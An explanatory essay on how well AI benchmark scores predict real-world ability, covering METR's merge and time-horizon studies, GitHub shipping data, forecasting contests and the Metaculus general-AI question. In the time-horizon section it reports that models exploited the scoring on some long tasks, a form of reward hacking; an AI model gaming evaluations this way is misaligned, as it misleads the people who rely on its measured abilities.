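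Other methods give much higher estimates, but these are easier to doubt. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. The developers in the first study had misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate that seven employees' AI-assisted tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI explains of a similar estimate that engineers without AI would not have written some of the code, because it would not have been worth the time.

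### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In a real project, a code change has to pass automated tests like those in SWE-bench Verified, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, also has to accept it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

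The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

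Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the bug. The maintainers were judging the code itself, so companies' slowness to adopt AI does not explain these problems.

The comparison nonetheless put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback and the human-written changes were finished versions. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems and does not claim to have found a basic limit on ability. METR also assumed that any change that failed the tests was bad. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified makes that assumption less certain, but METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected acceptable code.

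The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified did not mean a model could produce acceptable fixes for 60% of such bugs on its first try.

### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows AI's effects through the whole process of making software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task unsupervised. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all of them.

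| Measure | Activity relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits thus rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people still have to review the code and prepare it for release, and that more code is a poor substitute for their effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that code and human effort can't replace each other at all. If the two matter equally at some stage, the output Y of that stage is

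Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. If H stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%, which is practically the maximum. (The equal weights are a simplification for this example.)

Counting releases treats one with ten new features the same as one with a single new feature, so the 30% may understate the gain. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared after mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

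These results are also observational, since developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no sign that adopters' activity had already been growing faster than other developers'. Still, if some developers adopted an agent because they were about to start a big project, the agent would look more productive than it is.

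*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, the amount of code rose by 30%, but the number of completed features did not change significantly. The average time from submitting a change to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

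The longer wait could be due entirely to reviewers' workload, since firms had more code to review and only 14% more employees reviewing it. The corrections are more likely to reflect the quality of the AI's code, though they could also reflect programmers checking their work less carefully before submitting it.

### Slow rollout or invalid test

People who think that benchmarks measure real ability can reply that organisations take time to change. Demirer and colleagues recall that in 1987 the economist Robert Solow noticed that productivity was sluggish despite heavy investment in computers. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), based partly on a survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, likewise concludes that most firms are limited by what the organisation can support rather than by what its employees can now do. Microsoft sells AI tools, so it has an interest in blaming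 its customers' organisations, but the review queues that Chen and Stratton describe show that the problem is real.

Without further evidence, people could use this reply to excuse any disappointing result. Researchers can test it by changing the workplace and the model separately. Suppose a company keeps the same model for two years while it hires reviewers and reorganises its work. If the number of useful features rises, the earlier shortfall came from a slow rollout. If the number does not rise however the company arranges the work, the benchmark probably overstated what the model could do.

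Suppose a company replaces a model that scores 60% on a benchmark with one that scores 80%, and changes nothing else. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote which code should approve more of the second model's work. If they don't, the extra 20 points did not measure an ability that matters to them, and reorganising the company will not change that.

METR's merge study comes closest to this second test, but its results are inconclusive. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, maintainers' approval rates rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automated test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a forum discussion of *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis of METR's data, one participant pointed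 out that nobody had measured approval rates as carefully for any later model.

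## What benchmark scores can and cannot forecast

People use benchmark scores to predict what AI will do in a few years. This requires estimating what score systems will reach, what ability that score implies, and what effect that ability will have outside the test.

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether AI will reduce the number of bookkeepers it needs by 2029. Its managers see a 90% chance that some system will score above 95% on a bookkeeping benchmark by then. If one does, they see a 50% chance that it can really keep a client's books, including the missing receipts and mislabelled invoices that the benchmark leaves out. If it can, they see a 40% chance that the firm will need fewer bookkeepers by 2029, and will not simply take on more clients. The chance that all of this happens is

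0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

Better forecasts of the score would hardly help the firm, since complete certainty that a system will pass 95% raises the result only to 0.20. Evidence about the benchmark's validity could change it much more. If the managers learned that high scorers nearly always cope with real books, and raised the 50% to 90%, the result would be 0.32. If they lowered it to 10%, the result would be about 0.04. (The firm might also need fewer bookkeepers for reasons unrelated to the benchmark, so 18% is not the total chance.)

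### Steinhardt's contest

The score is the easiest part of a forecast to check, because someone eventually publishes the result. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor whose group had released the MATH benchmark, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The table shows the forecasts for June 2022.

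| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying small images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters also gave a range of likely scores for each benchmark. The results for video and altered images fell toward the edges of these ranges, while those for MATH and MMLU fell far outside them. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress.

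The MATH forecast was so far off partly because of luck. It predicted a record of 12.7% on 30 June 2022, the day Google published Minerva's 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if Google had published a day later. Benchmark records can jump, so a forecaster who expects steady improvement may be badly wrong on a given date even with a good idea of the long-run trend. But the forecasters gave a jump almost no probability, and they should have given it more.

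The ranges were narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could enter. That limit can't be the whole explanation, though. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score with software that had no such limit, and Minerva's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

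Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023. He listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimated how much each would add. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again.

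Two good predictions are too few to establish a track record, and Steinhardt noticed that he had forgotten an important factor, that larger models usually also train on more data. The result also depended on the contest's rules. The paper behind the MATH record described another method that scored about ten points higher but didn't count because it used training data the rules excluded.

### Later tournaments and surveys

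In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some experts in the relevant field and others superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
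|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That comparison favors the rule, because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

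Forecasts made for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
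| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents had mostly come to the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their success therefore doesn't show that forecasters in general had improved. OpenAI's o3 also raised three of the five starting scores around the time of the survey, which gave some respondents a head start.

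The same people forecast benchmark scores accurately but did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2%, about three times the actual share. A 2026 edition of the survey followed, with results due after the end of the year.

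Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that some people with long timelines also predict fast progress on benchmarks. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure progress toward human-level machines. Even a long record of accurate score forecasts could not settle that disagreement.

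Surveys about practical tasks avoid part of this problem. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning experts in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 answers were reasonably accurate overall, though AI gained language skills sooner than the experts expected and skills in games and robotics later. In 2022, experts expected it would take years for AI to be able to write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

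### Curves with a ceiling

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it can't rise in a straight line for long. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year and the score follows the S-shaped formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares each year's score with a forecast that repeats the previous year's gain.

| Year | Actual score | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
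| 2 | 12% | – |
| 3 | 27% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 88% | 96% |
| 7 | 95% | 103% |

The forecaster underestimates progress while the score is low and overestimates it near the top, eventually predicting an impossible score. Someone looking only at the gains might also conclude that AI progress sped up until year 5 and then slowed, although capability rose at the same rate throughout.

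A better method is to extrapolate the ratio of right to wrong answers, which in this example grows by a factor of about 2.7 every year. But this works only if the forecaster knows the test's ceiling. If answer-key errors limit scores to 90%, a system that scores 85% can gain only five more points, and the ratio will soon stop growing.

Something like this may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark in the 2025 survey where forecasters overestimated the scores. Some forecast scores near 90%, reasoning that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the shortfall, because other analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems. OpenAI's audit found flaws in at least 16%, which makes that explanation more plausible. It is still not certain, because the many models Epoch AI had run together solved 87%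 of the problems, more than the best single model.

### Which benchmarks a forecaster looks at

Benchmark designers pick questions that current systems fail, so some early gains on a new benchmark come easily, and a forecaster who extrapolates from them will overestimate the speed of progress. Choosing benchmarks by whether systems have already solved them causes another error.

Suppose that designers release 20 benchmarks every year, and that half of them saturate after one year and half after five. The average lifetime is three years. At any time, about ten short-lived and 50 long-lived benchmarks are unsaturated. Someone who studies only these will find an average lifetime of 4.3 years, because most of the short-lived benchmarks have already saturated. Someone who studies only the saturated benchmarks among those released in the past four years will find just the short-lived ones, and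 conclude that benchmarks last one year. To estimate the average fairly, researchers have to track every benchmark from its release, including the forgotten ones.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

One popular forecast appears to skip the problem of scores altogether. Since January 2020 Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has collected predictions of when a limited kind of general AI will arrive, and about 1,800 people have taken part. But its definition of general AI is a short list of benchmarks. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the four criteria, which describe tasks that a typical college-educated person could do:

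- pass a Turing test strict enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges question a machine and a person and have to tell them apart;
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- score at the 75th percentile or above on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

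A single system must do all of this and also be able to explain its answers and describe what it is doing in the game.

A specialised system scored 90.1% in November 2019, meeting the Winograd criterion two months before the question opened. The SAT should also be easy for current models, because AI systems have reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad.

The Atari criterion is harder because it limits practice. Agent57 beat the human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2020, but it trained for billions of frames. The more efficient agent from 2022 still used about 1,800 hours of play per game, 18 times the limit. An agent can also beat the human score without visiting every room. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it plausible that a current model could learn the game within the limit, but *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time, whereas ARC's games wait for the player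 to move.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest criterion because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. A judge who suspects a weakness can keep probing it, as people do on Dynabench. Passing also takes preparation with little commercial value, since a company would have to build a model that pretends convincingly to be human and then organise a proper contest.

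A system might meet the Metaculus criteria without having the general ability they were meant to indicate. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical case in which someone fine-tunes GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd-style sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting system would have all three skills but be no more general than before. The example does not cover the fourth criterion, the Turing test, which such a system would probably fail. Still, it shows that Metaculus users are forecasting when a system will pass four tests, and anyone who reads that date as the arrival of general AI has to argue that passing the tests indicates general ability.

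### Why the date moved later

The table shows how the median forecast has changed. The first three values come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| When people made the forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| 2022 | October 2042 |
| 2023 | January 2026 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |
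| July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Latest value, probably autumn 2026 | September 2027 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved 16 months later, although models were quickly saturating benchmarks. Most of the shift probably has a simpler cause than forecasters losing confidence in AI progress.

In August 2025, forecasters gave the event a 25% chance of happening by January 2026 and a 50% chance of happening by April 2027. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, the chance of it happening by late July 2026 was about 36%. It had not happened by then, and ruling out those earlier dates would by itself have moved the median to around the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier. Forecasters had therefore become more optimistic about the pace of progress, even though their median had moved later.

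This calculation treats the crowd as one careful person, but many users rarely update their forecasts, and new users join. The criteria may also have mattered. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 scores can rise quickly without anyone holding a Loebner-style contest, so higher scores need not bring the date closer.

The most recent Metaculus median is 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts runs from September 2026 to November 2029. This median is undated, but it seems to be later than the June median of 23 June 2028, because the question had 682 comments by then, up from 617 in June. The median therefore seems to have moved almost ten months earlier since June. Astra's release may be the reason, but the figures don't confirm it.

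### METR's time horizon

METR tried to avoid the ceiling problem by measuring the length of the tasks a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Tasks can always be made longer, so the scale has no upper limit. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

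METR first times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, or estimates the time if nobody has finished the task. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that links the results to task length. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task of length t is

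p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the passes and fails.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1. It should succeed at 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. If β is 0.6, the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the model reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how much an employer could rely on them.

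### How the time horizon reached its limit

The scale has no upper limit, but the length of METR's tasks limits what it can measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take people 8 hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate falls to half, and estimates of that length depend heavily on the method of analysis.

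METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon in March 2026, illustrate the problem.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The second row is the oddest, because improving the model's results shortened its horizon by three hours. The formula doesn't handle occasional failures on very easy tasks well. It flattens the whole curve to fit them, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. With perfect results on short tasks, the curve can be steeper, so the horizon is shorter.

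The correction in the last row accounts for errors in the recorded task times. METR estimates that a single person's time on a task is often off by a factor of two or three. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include some that took unusually long by chance, so they are likely to be easier than they appear. METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain and thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these decisions. METR's usual margin of error is about a factor of two in each direction.

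On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the models had exploited the scoring.

METR released new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes them as evidence that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This agrees quite well with the earlier results, since doubling at that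 rate from 12 hours in February gives about 46 hours by September.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two examples from MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding longer tasks had extended the scale, but a model's horizon on checkable tasks still did not show how well it would do on tasks that call for judgment.

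### Extrapolating the horizon

Forecasters usually assume that the horizon will keep doubling at a fixed rate. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the more recent rate is about 3.5 months. This difference affects forecasts more than uncertainty about today's horizon does. From a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, models would need a little over seven doublings to reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours. They would get there in spring 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in mid-2030 at seven months. If the true horizon in February was only 6 hours, the faster estimate would be less than four months later.

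The faster trend may partly reflect which tasks METR chose, as the same forum post concedes. A participant in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend does not depend only on a handful of long tasks, because it goes back six years and also appears in other datasets. This is a good defence of the past trend, but it doesn't show that the trend will continue to year-long tasks, which nobody has yet used to test a model.

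A time horizon has no maximum score, but a horizon of a given length does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person that long. METR says that its human testers resemble new hires more than experienced staff, because they come to each task without knowing the project. Its tasks also have clear instructions and a definite measure of success. METR expects horizons for different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

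### Extrapolating a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed ceiling either, because researchers can keep linking harder benchmarks to older ones. It has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI puts recent growth at 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

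Points on the index mean little on their own, but a forecaster can convert them back into benchmark scores. By one estimate from around the end of 2025, an index value of 169 corresponded to a score of about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes another conversion, in which about five points equal one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that conversion, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the rates that METR's own data suggest.

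Agreement between the two methods makes the trend in test results more credible, but it is weak evidence about performance in real work. Both methods rely on tasks that a computer can mark, so they could overestimate practical ability in the same way.

Naam compares the extrapolations with data on how AI companies use their own models. He estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from the index are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because someone who knows a project may finish a task in as little as a tenth of the time METR's testers need, so a task that METR counts as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Adjusting for this tenfold difference would still leave the horizons from the index three to four times as long.

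Naam also argues that real ability is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. OpenAI's figures are less clear on this than he suggests. In March its agents completed 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By autumn they completed 46% of these, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Their success rate on the longer tasks in autumn was higher than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at this modest level of reliability had more than doubled in well under a year. Naam's slower trend is for tasks completed with 80% reliability, and task length at that level could easily grow at a different rate. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given the agents different kinds of task as the models improved.

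The success rate varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A forecast that converts one index value into one task length omits this difference, which an employer would need to know.

### What to infer from a saturated benchmark

When a benchmark saturates, a forecaster can expect good systems to do well on new questions of the same kind, unless contamination or a shortcut explains the scores. Similar tests in the same format will probably saturate soon too. The benchmark can't show how fast systems will improve from then on.

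How much saturation should change someone's opinion about a broader ability depends on how easily a system could have reached the same score without it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system can reason well about unfamiliar problems. A system with that ability would saturate a certain test 95% of the time. If developers can practise heavily for the test, a system without the ability might saturate it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a saturated score then raises the forecaster's estimate to

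(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.28.

If the test is so hard to practise for that only 10% of systems without the ability would saturate it, the same score raises the estimate to 0.70. Whether 60% or 10% is closer to the truth depends on the test's validity, which researchers have to assess with evidence from outside the benchmark, such as fresh questions in a new format or blind reviews of real work.

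A benchmark score also changes a forecast less if people expected it. The accounting firm had already estimated a 90% chance that a system would score above 95%. When a system does, the estimated chance that the firm will need fewer bookkeepers rises only from 18% to 20%, and its managers still don't know whether the system can keep a client's books.
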